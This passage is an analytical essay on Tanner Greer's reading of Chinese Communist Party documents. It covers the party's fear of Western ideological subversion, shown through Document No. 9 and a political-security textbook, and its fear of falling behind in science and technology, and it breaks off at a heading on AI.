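# Tanner Greer on Insecurity and Threat Perception in the Chinese Communist Party

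## Tanner Greer and the party texts he reads

Tanner Greer is an American essayist and researcher who writes about the Chinese Communist Party, which governs China and stands above its state institutions. His central claim is that the party's leaders fear that Western ideas, such as independent courts and universal human rights, will bring down their rule, and that China will fall behind in science and technology. Because he thinks they fear Western ideas, he doubts that Washington and Beijing can reach a lasting settlement. He bases these claims largely on what the party writes for its own members, so they depend heavily on whether he interprets that material correctly.

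Greer earned a bachelor's degree in history and politics from Brigham Young University–Hawaii in 2015 and then worked as a journalist and essayist, according to *Tanner Greer*, a profile by the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank. He writes a blog, The Scholar's Stage, and has published in The New York Times, Foreign Affairs and Foreign Policy. On the blog's *About the Author* page, he says he has also written for several conservative and literary magazines and describes his Mandarin as passable.

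In November 2022 Greer launched the Center for Strategic Translation, which finds and translates politically important Chinese documents and adds footnotes, introductory essays and a glossary. The Center is part of the American Governance Foundation, the nonprofit that publishes Palladium magazine. Greer was still the Center's director on 30 July 2024, when FPRI made him a non-resident fellow and published *Announcing a New Asia Program Fellow* (2024). He has since become deputy director of the China Open Source Observatory at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), where he works with Rush Doshi, who runs CFR's China programme. In 2026 CFR described the Observatory as a project to digitize and translate ten thousand Chinese government texts with the help of AI. The Observatory's *About Us* page repeats the Center's mission statement almost word for word, which suggests that Greer is doing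 the same job on a larger scale.

These are the writings that matter most for his argument about ideology and for his method:

- 2019: a review essay for Foreign Policy on the party's fear of ideological subversion.
- 23 September 2020: two short essays for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, on whether the United States and China can come to terms. The date comes from Greer's own footnotes in *Yes, We Are in an Ideological Competition With China*, the blog post in which he presented them.
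- 14 November 2022: the Palladium essay that announced the Center and explained why he founded it.
- January 2023: the Center's translation of a party textbook chapter on political security.

His essays on Chinese science and technology take up the other fear.

### How Greer reads a party document

Greer (2022), in *Why We Need the Center for Strategic Translation*, a Palladium essay, gives the fullest account of the method. The party had some 96 million members when he wrote, and its leaders cannot steer that many people in secret. They condense their plans and judgments into slogans, which recur in speeches, directives, regulations and daily propaganda until every official knows them. Under Xi Jinping, the party's leader since 2012, foreign scholars have lost access to archives and to interviews with officials, but they can still read the slogans because the party cannot run without them.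 Greer (2022), in *Introducing the Center for Strategic Translation*, advises readers to read what the party is saying, "then take it seriously." He collects leaders' speeches, party directives and training textbooks, and notes which set phrases recur and which other phrases appear with them. He also compares each phrase with the one it replaced and with the party's policies. He treats a recurring phrase as evidence of a priority, and a change in the phrase as evidence that the priority has changed.

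The Palladium essay gives the example of the party's changing judgment of the era. Mao Zedong held that "war and revolution" defined the world of his day, so he aided guerrillas abroad and had factories built deep inland, where they might survive a world war. Deng Xiaoping revised the judgment in 1984 to "peace and development," which signaled to officials that economic growth now came before military modernization. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the party debated whether to drop the formula and decided to keep it. Its leaders soon added that the first two decades of the century were a "period of important strategic opportunity." Three successive leaders endorsed this assessment in the four Party Congress reports from 2002 to 2017. In October 2022, Xi told the Party Congress that China had entered a period in which opportunities, risks and challenges were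 "concurrent." Greer concluded that the party no longer saw global economic integration as the theme of the age.

That is a lot to infer from one adjective, and Greer partly admits it. He writes that the full meaning of the new line will not be clear until lower offices turn it into policy. Still, people inside the system also read party texts this way. In *What is the deeper significance of the phrase ...*, a primer that Greer's Center translated, Chen Xiangyang argues that the same Congress raised state security to a new rank. His first piece of evidence is how the drafters arranged the report. Chen directs a research centre that, according to the Center, is funded and staffed by China's main intelligence agency. He has a professional interest in finding that security matters more than ever, but he presumably knows how officials read these reports.

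The other half of Greer's method, matching the party's words to its deeds, is harder to do well. In *The challenge of ideological insecurities*, one of the two Lowy essays, he compares Xi's warnings about subversion with the repression in Xinjiang and the party's interference operations abroad, and interprets these policies as responses to fear of subversion. The policies do fit the warnings, but they could also have other causes, which a short essay has no room to rule out.

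### The party's security vocabulary

Greer's argument relies mostly on a few terms. One is *peaceful evolution*, the gradual change of a communist system into a liberal one through outside influence, without war. In 1958 John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, predicted that internal pressures would change the character of communist regimes, and he wanted American policy to speed up the change peacefully. Mao adopted the term in response and saw Dulles's approach as a strategy for undoing his revolution. Deng came to the same view after the Tiananmen protests and the fall of the Berlin Wall, when he accused the United States and its allies of waging a world war "without smoke or gunpowder."

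*Hostile forces* are the people and organisations, at home or abroad, that the party believes want to end its rule. The phrase comes from the early Soviet Union, and Chinese communists adopted it late in Mao's life. According to the Center's glossary, it has lasted because it lets officials imply that foreigners are behind a protest without naming them or showing how they are involved. Officials thus avoid both the burden of proof and a diplomatic quarrel. The glossary adds that, as relations with Washington have worsened, the phrase has often become a thinly veiled reference to the United States and its allies.

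*Political security* is the safety of the party's rule and of the socialist system. Party doctrine does not separate the safety of the country from the survival of its government, though an English reader will expect "national security" to mean only the former. Hellström's *Security*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of party language, defines state security as the consolidation of the party's ruling position and its protection from threats at home and abroad. This definition is independent of Greer's work, so it is a useful check on the Center's.

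*Ideological security* is a narrower term that means protecting the party's official beliefs from rival ideas such as constitutional democracy. It matters to the party because it thinks a loss of belief would lead to a loss of power. In *Ideological Security as National Security*, Blanchette introduces an essay by Tang Aijun, a researcher at the Central Party School, who sees official ideology as what holds a diverse society together. Tang proposes an early-warning system for ideological risks.

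All of this belongs to the *Total National Security Paradigm*, Xi's doctrine that politics, culture, the economy and technology are matters of national security. Xi announced it on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, and a Party Congress adopted it in October 2017, according to a party article available from CSIS in English and Chinese as *全面贯彻总体国家安全观*. English writers also call it the Overall National Security Outlook, the Comprehensive National Security Concept or the Holistic Approach to National Security. Xi distinguished "traditional" security, which concerns territory and foreign armies, from "non-traditional" security, which covers dangers that soldiers cannot deal with. He listed fields including the military, the economy, culture, information and ecology, and the party has since added food and biology.

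*Total National Security Paradigm*, a glossary entry from the Center for Strategic Translation, describes Xi's approach to security as differing from that of earlier leaders more in scale than in concept. Officials under his two predecessors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, had also warned that dissent, protest, online media and corruption threatened the party's hold on power. Xi turned these warnings into a system and created offices to support it. According to the entry, China was spending more on internal security than on its armed forces by the Party Congress of 2022. Blanchette goes further and describes China under Xi as turning into a "garrison state," in which security has taken over nearly every other field of policy. The government has continued to emphasize security. Erickson (2025), in *New White Paper*, reproduces an official paper on national security that Beijing issued on 12 May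 2025, which includes a chapter on the security system and its parts.

### A textbook chapter on political security

The best single place to see these terms in use is the Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Predominant Position of Political Security*, Kitsch Liao's English translation of the sixth chapter of a party textbook, *The Total National Security Paradigm: A Study Outline*. The Central Propaganda Department and the office of the Central National Security Commission wrote the book together, released it on 14 April 2022, and sent it to party committees at every level for group study. It is about 150 pages long and contains nothing secret. Its intended readers are cadres, the party's officials, who number in the millions and mostly have no training in security.

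The authors put political security first because, in their view, everything else depends on the party staying in power. At its most basic, they write, political security means safeguarding the party's leadership and the system it calls Socialism with Chinese Characteristics. Without it, the country would fall apart "like a sheet of loose sand," and the party could never restore China to national greatness. The book's layout reflects this ranking, with political security the only field given a chapter to itself, ahead even of military defence. Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* comes from the chapter after it.

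The doctrine holds that ordinary risks can turn into political ones. A local grievance or private dispute may grow until it threatens the party's position, so cadres must learn to spot trouble early and end it while it is still small. By this logic, almost any problem, however minor, can count as a security matter.

The first threat the authors discuss is "color revolution," the party's term for popular uprisings that it believes Western governments arrange, such as those in Georgia and Ukraine in the early 2000s. They write that hostile forces want one in China and "do not rest, not even for a moment." They say the attack usually starts with ideas, because the other defences are hard to hold once people's beliefs give way. They therefore argue that in ideological conflict "we have no way to compromise and no place to retreat to," a claim that bears directly on Greer's doubts about diplomacy.

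The chapter then turns to the areas cadres must defend. The internet is the main battlefield, and all news platforms and their staff must come under party control. Schools are the front line because hostile forces try hardest to win over the young, and teachers may not use academic freedom as cover for attacks on Marxism. Ethnic minorities must put a common Chinese identity above their own, and religious groups must guard against infiltration from abroad.

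The fifth and last part is about the party itself and treats corruption as the main threat. The authors quote Xi's 2014 remark that corruption and bad conduct inside the party are its "biggest risk and challenge." They write that corruption is the problem most likely to overthrow the party, and that a party that fails to discipline itself will sooner or later lose its qualification to rule. They tie this to ideology by claiming that officials who lose their faith in Marxism become greedy. Still, ranking corruption this high is odd in a text about foreign subversion, and it suggests that the party's sense of danger is broader than a fear of the West.

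The Center's introduction differs somewhat from the chapter. Its byline is "The Editors" rather than Greer, who directed the Center at the time. The editors added the phrase "peaceful evolution," which does not occur in the chapter, and the history that runs from Mao's reaction to Dulles, through Deng, to Xi. They also make some passages more specific. The chapter says that uproar on the internet is never spontaneous and is always the work of "numerous actors" following a plan. The editors identify the planners as hostile forces, which the surrounding paragraphs make likely but that passage does not state. The chapter blames "the West" and "hostile forces" throughout and never names the United States.

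The textbook quotes unnamed Western politicians who said years ago that the internet had given them a way to deal with China. Chinese media attribute the words to Madeleine Albright, a former US Secretary of State, but the editors could not find the quotation and judge it probably spurious. They did find that Bill Clinton predicted in 2000 that the internet would help to change China, and that he compared Beijing's attempts at censorship to nailing Jell-O to the wall. They allow that remarks like these may be enough to justify the party's worry.

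The introduction covers the internet, schools and minorities but leaves out corruption, the subject of the chapter's fifth part. Anyone who reads only the introduction will learn that the party fears foreign enemies, but not that the party's own authors, following Xi, call corruption the biggest danger.

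## The fear of ideological subversion

On 21 November 2019 Foreign Policy published "Xi Jinping Knows Who His Enemies Are," Greer's review of *Inside the Mind of Xi Jinping* by the French journalist François Bougon. Greer reprinted long passages of the review in a post on The Scholar's Stage with the same title as the book. Greer finds that Xi has two obsessions. The first is restoring Mao's reputation and the spirit of self-sacrifice that Xi remembers from seven years of farm work in his youth. The second is defeating the hostile forces that Xi thinks are weakening the public's faith in the party.

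Much of this comes from Bougon, who calls Xi a "culture warrior" and dates the party's sense of ideological siege to the last years of Hu Jintao's leadership. The review blames Xi's culture war for the jailing of historians, the censorship of literary journals, the campaign against Chinese Christians and the detention centres in Xinjiang. Greer traces the sense of siege back further, to the late 1980s, citing the scholars John Garver and Matthew Johnson. He also argues that the same impulse explains why the party watches and coerces activists, students, dissidents and Chinese-language media abroad, which he notes Bougon does not mention. Because ideas cross borders, he reasons, a party that fears them must also act abroad.

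The argument has four parts:

1. Party leaders believe that the West destroyed the Soviet Communist Party through cultural subversion.
2. They believe that the West is trying to do the same to them.
3. They believed this before Xi took power.
4. The belief drives what they do.

One can accept the first three and still reject the fourth, which is roughly the position of the more careful critics of this kind of argument.

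### The lesson of the Soviet collapse

Greer writes that Xi has described the Soviet Union as a victim of subversion in numerous speeches, but he does not quote one there. His *Two Case Studies in Communist Insecurity*, also published on The Scholar's Stage a few months earlier, gives better evidence. It consists mostly of two long extracts from Bougon. One describes a three-hour documentary about the Soviet collapse that party members across China watched at private screenings in 2013. The party's discipline commission, which investigates corrupt and disloyal officials, devised the film with a research centre at the national Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing.

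The narrator dates the disaster to 25 February 1956, when Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in a secret speech to a party congress. The filmmakers argue that once Soviet communists began to attack their own idols, they could doubt anything, and that this doubt produced Mikhail Gorbachev and his allies. Under Western influence, these men allowed rival parties and NGOs, freed the press, privatised industry and cut the tie between the party and the army. The filmmakers accuse Gorbachev of selling himself to the Americans and close by warning party members against Western money, Western ideas and "hostile forces."

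The film supports Greer's reading, though his summary of the party's view is simpler than the film's story. In his summary, the United States and its allies destroyed the Soviet party, whereas in the film the Soviet leaders lose their faith first and the West then makes use of them. A viewer would learn to fear foreigners, but would learn at least as much about what happens when leaders criticise the party's past, which is a lesson that suits a discipline commission.

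Bougon says the film set the tone for Xi's first year. But the crew shot it in early 2012, months before Xi became party leader, so it is also evidence that officials under his predecessors already thought this way.

### Document No. 9

Bougon treats a remark Xi made in 2009 as an especially important statement of Xi's beliefs. Xi complained about well-fed foreigners who like to point the finger, and added that China "is not the one exporting revolution." This implies that somebody else is. However, Greer is quoting the English edition of a French book that quotes a Chinese speech, and the implication depends on the words "not the one," which may partly reflect a translator's choices. CSIS's *Translation Matters* describes a worse case, in which a 2020 State Department study based conclusions about China's long-term aims partly on a faulty translation of phrases in a speech by Xi.

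Xi spoke much more plainly on 5 January 2013, soon after he took office, when he told officials at the Central Party School that hostile forces were smearing the history of the revolution to incite people to overthrow the party. Three months later the Central Committee's General Office sent officials a circular with the same message. It is usually called Document No. 9 because it was the ninth such paper of the year. A Chinese-language magazine in the United States obtained the text, and ChinaFile published an English translation in *Document 9* (2013).

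The circular, dated 22 April 2013, lists seven "false ideological trends":

- Western constitutional democracy, including independent courts and competing parties
- "universal values," the claim that Western ideas of freedom and human rights apply to everyone
- civil society, meaning citizens' groups that the party does not control
- neoliberalism, or unrestrained markets and privatisation
- the Western idea of a free press
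- "historical nihilism," the party's name for unwelcome accounts of its past
- doubts about the party's reforms, or about whether its system is still socialist

The document treats each of these as an attack on something that supports party rule. It says that civil society, for example, would dismantle the party's "social foundation." It accuses Western embassies, media and NGOs in China of cultivating anti-government forces, and predicts that the pressure will last as long as the party stays in power. It orders officials to put ideology high on the daily agenda, keep the media in the hands of people who agree with the Central Committee, and leave no outlet for incorrect views. It also admits that talk of universal values can be persuasive because the West has led for so long in economics, military affairs, science and technology, which ties the fear of subversion to the fear of falling behind.

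This is strong evidence that party leaders think the West is working against them, or at least that they want their officials to think so. The party did not intend the public to see the circular. According to the Washington Examiner's *Forbidden Thoughts*, Gao Yu confessed on television to leaking a "highly confidential document," and her lawyer all but acknowledged that it was this one. In 2013 ChinaFile's editors could not tell whether the circular represented the views of the whole leadership or of one faction, though its text says the central leadership had approved it. ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later* (2023) treats it as an early statement of the main themes of Xi's rule.

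Greer draws too much from Document No. 9 in one respect. In his Lowy essay, he points out that the threats named in party directives are ideas such as independent judiciaries, rather than the American nuclear arsenal or the US alliance with Japan. Two of the phrases he quotes there appear in Document No. 9. That document shows that the party fears these ideas, but not that it fears them more than American weapons, because a report on the ideological sphere would not be expected to discuss missiles. Greer would need a document that ranks the two. The party textbook that puts political security ahead of military defence is better evidence of such a ranking.

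Not everything on the list is Western. It includes doubts about the reforms, among them the left-wing criticism that they have gone too far and made China a "state capitalist" country. The document also objects to calls for officials to disclose their assets. Any organised challenge to the party's account of itself seems to count as a threat, whether or not it came from abroad.

### When the fear began

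The three starting dates that Greer gives or cites mark different events. In October 2011, near the end of his time in office, Hu told the Central Committee that the West was still strong and China weak in world culture and public opinion. He warned that international forces would Westernize and divide the country if this did not change. Johnson quotes the speech in a chapter of Chiu, Kardon and Kelly's *The Life of the Party* (2025), where he argues that under Hu and Xi "color revolution" replaced "peaceful evolution" as the party's most threatening image of political change. Bougon's date therefore fits a change of vocabulary and perhaps a rise in alarm, but the fear began earlier, since the Central Committee had already warned of foreign plots to "Westernize" and "divide" China in 1996, under Jiang Zemin.

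In the late 1980s, party leaders concluded that subversion had nearly worked. Days after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, Deng told its commanders that the protesters had wanted to set up a "completely Westernized bourgeois republic." The Soviet collapse two years later seemed to confirm the danger. Jiang extended the idea to the party's own conduct, saying in 1991 that resisting peaceful evolution required a constant fight against corruption, because corruption gave hostile forces a pretext for attack. This may explain why corruption ranks so high in the 2022 textbook.

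Johnson's 2020 article for the China research project Sinopsis, *Safeguarding socialism*, starts with Mao. In 1956 Khrushchev's speech and the protests in Poland and Hungary convinced Mao that Dulles was serious about peaceful evolution. The idea entered party doctrine in November 1959, when Mao called a meeting of senior leaders in Hangzhou to discuss it and had his secretary prepare Chinese translations of three of Dulles's speeches.

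Greer's review traced the fear back only to the late 1980s, but his September 2020 Lowy essay traced it to Mao, which is the better starting point. His agreement with Johnson is not quite independent support for that date, because *Peaceful Evolution*, a glossary entry from Greer's own Center for Strategic Translation, lists Johnson's article among its sources.

### From fear to policy

Bougon's other example is the clearest case of the fear leading to action. In 2014 the discipline commission inspected the Academy of Social Sciences, which employs thousands of researchers. The inspector reported that it had "ideological problems" and that foreign forces had infiltrated it. The Academy responded by publishing four books over the next two years attacking historical nihilism, neoliberalism, universal values and Western constitutional democracy, all targets in Document No. 9. Three of the books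 share a preface that calls Western values an "ideological trap" meant to replace Marxism.

Greer himself adds the coercion of critics abroad, and his review supports this point with an argument but no comparable document. Johnson partly fills the gap with a 1994 article by Wang Huning, who was then an academic in Shanghai and later helped make policy as an adviser to Jiang, Hu and Xi. Wang argued that Western culture was eroding the sovereignty of weaker states. He suggested that the surest defence was to control the international system itself, or at least to make Western cultural dominance harder to sustain. This gives a reason for acting abroad, but Wang did not discuss pressure on individual exiles.

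If party leaders have held this fear since the 1950s, it cannot by itself explain why policy changed under Xi, a difficulty Greer does not address in the review. Deng warned in March 1979 that foreigners were colluding with the party's critics at home, yet he opened the economy to foreigners. Jiang and Hu shared his worry and tied China more closely to world markets. *The myth of the master strategist* (Sussex and Clarke, 2022), written for Australia's Centre for Defence Research, emphasizes this variation. It does not discuss Greer, but it criticizes the wider habit of explaining Chinese policy by ideology, which it says is usually one of many "probable and partial causes." It follows the political scientist Guoguang Wu, who argues that Xi's predecessors promoted markets because they thought markets would preserve the party's dictatorship, whereas Xi thinks markets endanger it. On this view,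 Xi differs from them in his calculation about power, not in his ideology.

The objection works against the view that Xi acts out of devotion to Marx, but less well against Greer. A leader who cares only about keeping power still needs some idea of what might take it away, and Greer's claim is about that idea. If Xi has calculated that foreign books and NGOs could bring the party down, he holds the belief that Greer attributes to him. The objection does show that the belief is not a sufficient explanation without other causes, such as the spread of the internet, the uprisings in Georgia and Ukraine, or Xi's own judgment of the risks.

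### Whether the leaders believe it

All of this evidence is what party leaders have said and written, and they benefit from saying it. An official who fears infiltration will accept tighter discipline, and a leader who can link a rival to foreign enemies has an easy way to remove him. According to the memoirs of Bo Yibo, then a senior official, Mao thought in 1959 that colleagues who criticised his Great Leap Forward might be linked to enemies abroad. Even the Center for Strategic Translation's *Hostile Forces*, another glossary entry, describes the party as exploiting the threat "to instill urgency in its cadres."

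Greer writes that Xi constantly invokes the heroes of Maoist propaganda, such as the selfless soldier Lei Feng, and is not much concerned that their deeds were exaggerated or invented. Xi thinks that people who have not sacrificed anything for the revolution need myths to make them willing to. If he will tell false stories about heroes to raise morale, he could also tell them about enemies. Elsewhere in the review, Greer says that Xi defends Mao partly out of political need and partly out of real attachment, but he does not allow for mixed motives in Xi's warnings about the West.

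Joseph Torigian, a historian of elite politics in China and the Soviet Union, is a useful source because he distrusts large claims about ideology. His *Xi Jinping and Ideology* warns that outsiders have often misjudged its role in communist states, and that tying it to particular actions is very hard. He finds that Xi dislikes dogmatism but is constantly concerned with conviction and dedication. Yet he also concludes that Xi believes Washington uses ideological infiltration against the party and will do so more and more. Torigian thus accepts that Xi holds the belief on which Greer's argument depends. He counts this belief as a possible sign that Xi's approach is changing, which suggests that the fear has grown and was not simply inherited unchanged from Mao.

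Better evidence would come from occasions when leaders had little to gain from pretending, and Johnson describes one. In October 1989 two senior Chinese leaders, Qiao Shi and Wan Li, told visiting East German communists that imperialists had worked with enemies inside China to bring about the Tiananmen protests. Their account matched the public one, even though they were talking to allies and had no Chinese cadres to discipline. This is some evidence that they were sincere, but it is not decisive. The story was useful to them even in private, because they had a massacre to justify and it put part of the blame on Zhao Ziyang, the party leader whom Deng had just removed.

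A harder test would be a case where the belief conflicted with the leader's interest, such as Xi protecting a valuable ally from a charge of foreign links that he knew to be false, or ruining one over a charge he believed. The closed party archives might contain such cases. Spending on internal security is not enough to answer the question, because a government that feared only its own citizens would spend the money too. Xi's message to the president of Kazakhstan in January 2022, which praised him for crushing protests and condemned outsiders for plotting a color revolution there, is also an imperfect test. It was addressed to a foreigner, but Chinese state media published it, so it had an audience at home as well.

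The party can both believe in the threat of subversion and use it, and its history makes that likely. In another chapter of Chiu and colleagues' volume, Blanchette points out that the party's rivals almost wiped it out in 1927, and he regards many of its fears of subversion as reasonable. He adds that rulers without a popular mandate also tend to imagine plots and uprisings, so some of the fear is paranoia. Not everyone in the system shares it. Boehler's *Party's attempt to crack whip comes under fire* reported that Yang Tianshi, a senior scholar and government adviser, had criticised Document No. 9 for mistaking legitimate calls for reform for the work of hostile forces. Yang wrote as though its drafters had made an honest error, though that may have been the safest way to disagree.

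Using the fear of subversion may also strengthen it. The Academy of Social Sciences helped make the film about Western subversion before an inspector accused the Academy of harbouring foreign influence. The books that followed are weak evidence of what its researchers thought, because the researchers had just learned the danger of seeming lax. But if other institutions respond to inspections in the same way, Xi will keep receiving reports that subversion is widespread, and very few that might persuade him otherwise.

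## The fear of falling behind in science and technology

Chinese schools teach the country's nineteenth-century defeats as a lesson that "the backwards will be beaten." Pupils learn that British and French troops destroyed the Old Summer Palace in Beijing and that eight foreign armies later occupied the city. Greer, in *Mr. Science, Meet Mr. Stability* (2019), takes this account from a Twitter thread by Zhang Chenchen, who adds that nobody told the pupils the beatings were wrong. Greer concludes that most Chinese do not think it wrong for strong countries to pick on weak ones. One thread about school lessons cannot support so broad a claim, but his argument depends only on the belief that a country which falls behind in technology will perish. He thinks most of Chinese society shares that belief with the party.

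Greer wrote the essay for the seventieth anniversary of the People's Republic, and it begins with the harm done by isolation. Mao's government expelled foreign influence so thoroughly that by the late 1960s ordinary Chinese knew the outside world only through propaganda. This served ideological control, but it also kept the leaders ignorant of how far behind China was. Deng had lived in France in the 1920s, and when he returned in 1975 the changes there stunned him. Other leaders made similar trips over the next few years and came home equally shocked.

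The title refers to early twentieth-century reformers who hoped that "Mr. Science" and "Mr. Democracy" would save China. Greer says the party kept science but replaced democracy with stability, and policies that help one tend to harm the other. Scientific progress requires China to send millions of people abroad, let foreigners in, and allow people to exchange ideas without party supervision. Greer writes that all of this is dangerous, but that falling behind is dangerous too.

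Greer's main example is Chinese who travel abroad. Censors can no longer decide what a student reads once she leaves for a foreign university, but the party cannot keep her at home without losing the skills she would bring back. It can still change what she finds there, such as which Chinese-language newspapers survive and who dares to speak at a meeting. He thinks this is why the party uses "violence, surveillance, blackmail, and bribery" to control speech overseas.

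A reader objected under the post that the party could never silence the Western media, and that most Chinese who live abroad for a few years keep their loyalties. Greer replied that the party needs to control only Chinese-language media. He wrote that Chinese abroad keep largely to themselves and that most get their news from WeChat, which the party already controls. He did not answer the point about loyalties. That point suggests that the danger is smaller than the party believes, but it does not refute Greer, since the party may fear a change of heart that seldom happens.

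A more serious weakness, which his review of Bougon shares, is that Greer cites no party document to support his explanation. If he is right, the pressure should be heaviest where Chinese students and scientists gather and lighter on exiles they are unlikely to meet, but he does not make that comparison. Chinese writers do treat exchange itself as a risk. Li, in *The Fundamental Reasons, Lessons, and Insights*, warns that the West infiltrates China through cultural and economic exchange. Dai Huijiao (2025), who teaches in the arts school of Nanchang University, wants officials to check foreign partner universities, imported courses and staff exchanges for hidden values. Dai also wants the exchanges to continue, which is a small example of the balance Greer describes. But the proposal concerns defences inside China, and Dai, as a provincial lecturer, does not set policy.

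### A theory of technology and power

Greer's later essays on science are more about ambition than fear. *Xi Believes China Can Win a Scientific Revolution* (Greer and Yu, 2024), an essay for Foreign Policy, tries to explain a choice that puzzled Western economists. Although China had a property bubble, heavy debts and weak consumer spending, the government's work report of March 2024 put modernizing industry first and science and education second, ahead of domestic demand, which had been the top priority a year earlier. In *Xi Jinping’s Plan to Save China Through Science* (2024), a companion post that reprints much of the essay, Greer says the choice looked to critics like cooking an egg with a wrench. He did not think the leaders were stupid, so he looked for the theory that made the choice sensible to them.

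He finds three premises:

1. Science and technology contribute more than anything else to national strength and economic growth.
2. They advance in sudden leaps, and the countries that leap first gain a disproportionate share of wealth and power.
3. The next leap has already begun.

The party's phrase for such a leap is a "new round of techno-scientific revolution and industrial transformation." According to the Center for Strategic Translation's glossary entry *New Round of Techno-Scientific Revolution and Industrial Transformation*, the phrase entered the party's official vocabulary at a Politburo study session in 2013. The earlier rounds were steam power, then steel, electricity and industrial chemicals, then computing. Britain led the first and the United States the others, and each became the strongest power of its time. Xi told Chinese scientists in 2016 that their country had missed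 one revolution after another and, as a result, sank from a world power to a "semi-colonial, semi-feudal country." This is the same lesson taught in schools, but Xi adds urgency to it. In *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science*, he says that China has reached a "historical crossroads."

The theory has influenced appointments as well as speeches. In *China’s new scientists*, a Chatham House paper, Yu Jie (2023) notes that five scientists joined the 24-member Politburo in October 2022 and takes this as a sign of Xi's determination to make China self-reliant.

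Scholars dispute the second premise. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, Ding (2021) accepts that technological revolutions can change the ranking of powers. But he argues that a country rises by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, throughout its economy, rather than by dominating the new industries and taking the profits, as the usual account holds. If so, a country could pioneer the next revolution and gain less from it than a rival that adopted the results more widely. Some Chinese thinking is already closer to Ding's view than to the slogan. Researchers at Fudan University describe China's approach to advanced AI as putting it to use across all industries, and contrast this with an American focus on the models themselves.

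### Two bets and the Soviet example

Greer and Yu conclude that Beijing has made two bets: that the world is about to go through an economic change as large as the Industrial Revolution, and that China will lead it. By the party's own theory, the worst result would be for the change to happen without China leading it, because China would then be repeating the failure of the Qing dynasty. Analysts at the Hoover Institution (2025), an American research centre, also call the policy a gamble and trace it to China's debt, slowing growth and ageing population.

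Greer and Yu offer the Soviet bloc as a warning. The Soviet Union hoped to lead the computer revolution, and its allies in Eastern Europe hoped to become the world's best high-end manufacturers. The new industries failed, the technology did not spread, and the products could not compete on price. By the 1980s the governments had to pay for these efforts, and one after another turned to austerity and then collapsed. Beijing blames the collapse on subversion and corruption, and its propagandists say little about communist governments that trusted too much in new technology.

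One reader of the post replied that the Soviets failed because their institutions were bad at innovation, and that they would have lost ground even faster if they had not tried. Another reader answered that Eastern European governments borrowed heavily to build new industries and the debt destroyed them. The first reader's argument fits China better. The Soviet precedent is alarming only if China is also bad at innovation, and Greer and Yu report that China already leads the world in sales of electric vehicles and that Huawei's suppliers are making advanced chips.

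### What the intelligence analysts left out

One of their main sources is a chapter from *National Security and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, a 2021 book by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. King, who translated the chapter, says the institute is affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. Greer sums up the chapter's message as "national power is a function of total factor productivity." Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The editors at Greer's Center observed that the authors do not mention espionage, sabotage or ideological subversion, which he found remarkable in a book with "national security" in its title.

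If analysts linked to an intelligence agency can explain why great powers rise and fall without mentioning subversion, perhaps the fear of subversion is less fundamental than Greer claims.

*General Laws of the Rise of Great Powers*, as the Center for Strategic Translation titles its translation, is broader than Greer's summary. The authors call population, territory and natural resources the "most fundamental factors," and they devote a long passage to strong leaders. They also say that a stable government does more good for a developing country than "Western-style democracy," and that many countries that accepted Western economic advice "sank into political turmoil." They list the ruling party's loss of authority among the main causes of the Soviet collapse. The chapter therefore expresses the party's worry about liberal ideas, but it does not describe a foreign plot.

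The omission may also have ordinary explanations. King thinks the author is probably an analyst in the institute's world economics section, who might be expected to write about productivity. The institute published a separate book on culture and national security in 2022. The Central Party School essay that CSIS translated as *Ideological Security in the Framework of the Overall National Security Outlook* treats Western values as a means of overthrowing the party. Greer cautions that the institute does not speak for the whole system.

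The omission is therefore poor evidence that the leaders do not fear subversion, but it does count against the stronger idea that ideological fear explains everything else they do. The authors derive the need for technology from the history of Britain, the United States and China. Their argument would work just as well for a government with no ideology to protect, so the fear of falling behind seems to have a separate origin. Greer's 2019 essay allows for this, since two fears can conflict only if neither is a form of the other.

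The chapter also supports the 2019 essay more directly. The authors write that isolation "inevitably leads to decline," and they credit immigrants with much of America's success, including the atomic bomb and Silicon Valley. So even analysts tied to state security accept that closing the country would be dangerous.

### The goal in 2026

In March 2026 Greer published *China and the Future of Science*, a speech he had given to a private gathering of American technologists. Greer (2026) says that a Leninist party needs a goal to hold it together. Under Mao the goal was first to seize power and then to wage class struggle. From the 1980s through the 2010s it was to get rich. Now, he argues, it is to lead humanity through the next techno-scientific revolution.

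Judged by Greer's usual method, this interpretation is debatable, because the party's formal "Basic Line" still makes economic construction the central task, as it has since the 1980s. Greer argues in a footnote that Xi has kept the phrase but changed its meaning, and he has some evidence. The party's recommendations for the new Five-Year Plan, issued in October 2025, ranked a modern industrial system as the first strategic task and self-reliance in science and technology as the second, and Xi called self-reliance "the most important thing" for high-quality development. The final plan, published in March 2026, calls for national spending on research and development to grow by more than 7 per cent a year on average. But the plan's stated goal is only for China to match or lead the world in more fields, which is much less ambitious than leading humanity.

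Most of the speech is about how far China has come. Greer begins with the Leiden Ranking, which counts each university's papers among the most-cited tenth in their fields. In the mid-2000s, six of the top ten universities were American. Now eight are Chinese, with Zhejiang University first, and the only American one is Harvard, in third place. In Nature's rankings, the top 25 institutions in chemistry are all Chinese, though Americans still lead in the biological sciences. In 66 of the 74 advanced technologies tracked by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, most of the ten institutions that publish the most high-impact research are Chinese.

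Greer admits in a footnote that the Leiden figures measure volume, and that measures based on proportion are "far friendlier to the United States." A university that doubles its output of papers will tend to double its number of highly cited ones, even if its average paper is no better. He says the choice of measure does not change his argument, because the trend is what counts. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Chinese science is standing still, but a trend in volume does not show whether the average paper has improved.

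Greer's examples from industry support his argument better. Chinese researchers came to dominate academic work on batteries more than a decade ago, and China now makes 80 per cent of the world's battery cells. It has 102 nuclear reactors running or under construction, up from fewer than 30 fifteen years ago. Greer asks his audience whether they think this growth is unrelated to the number of nuclear engineers China trains. It probably is related, but cheap credit and state orders also contribute, and he does not try to separate the causes.

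### The place of AI

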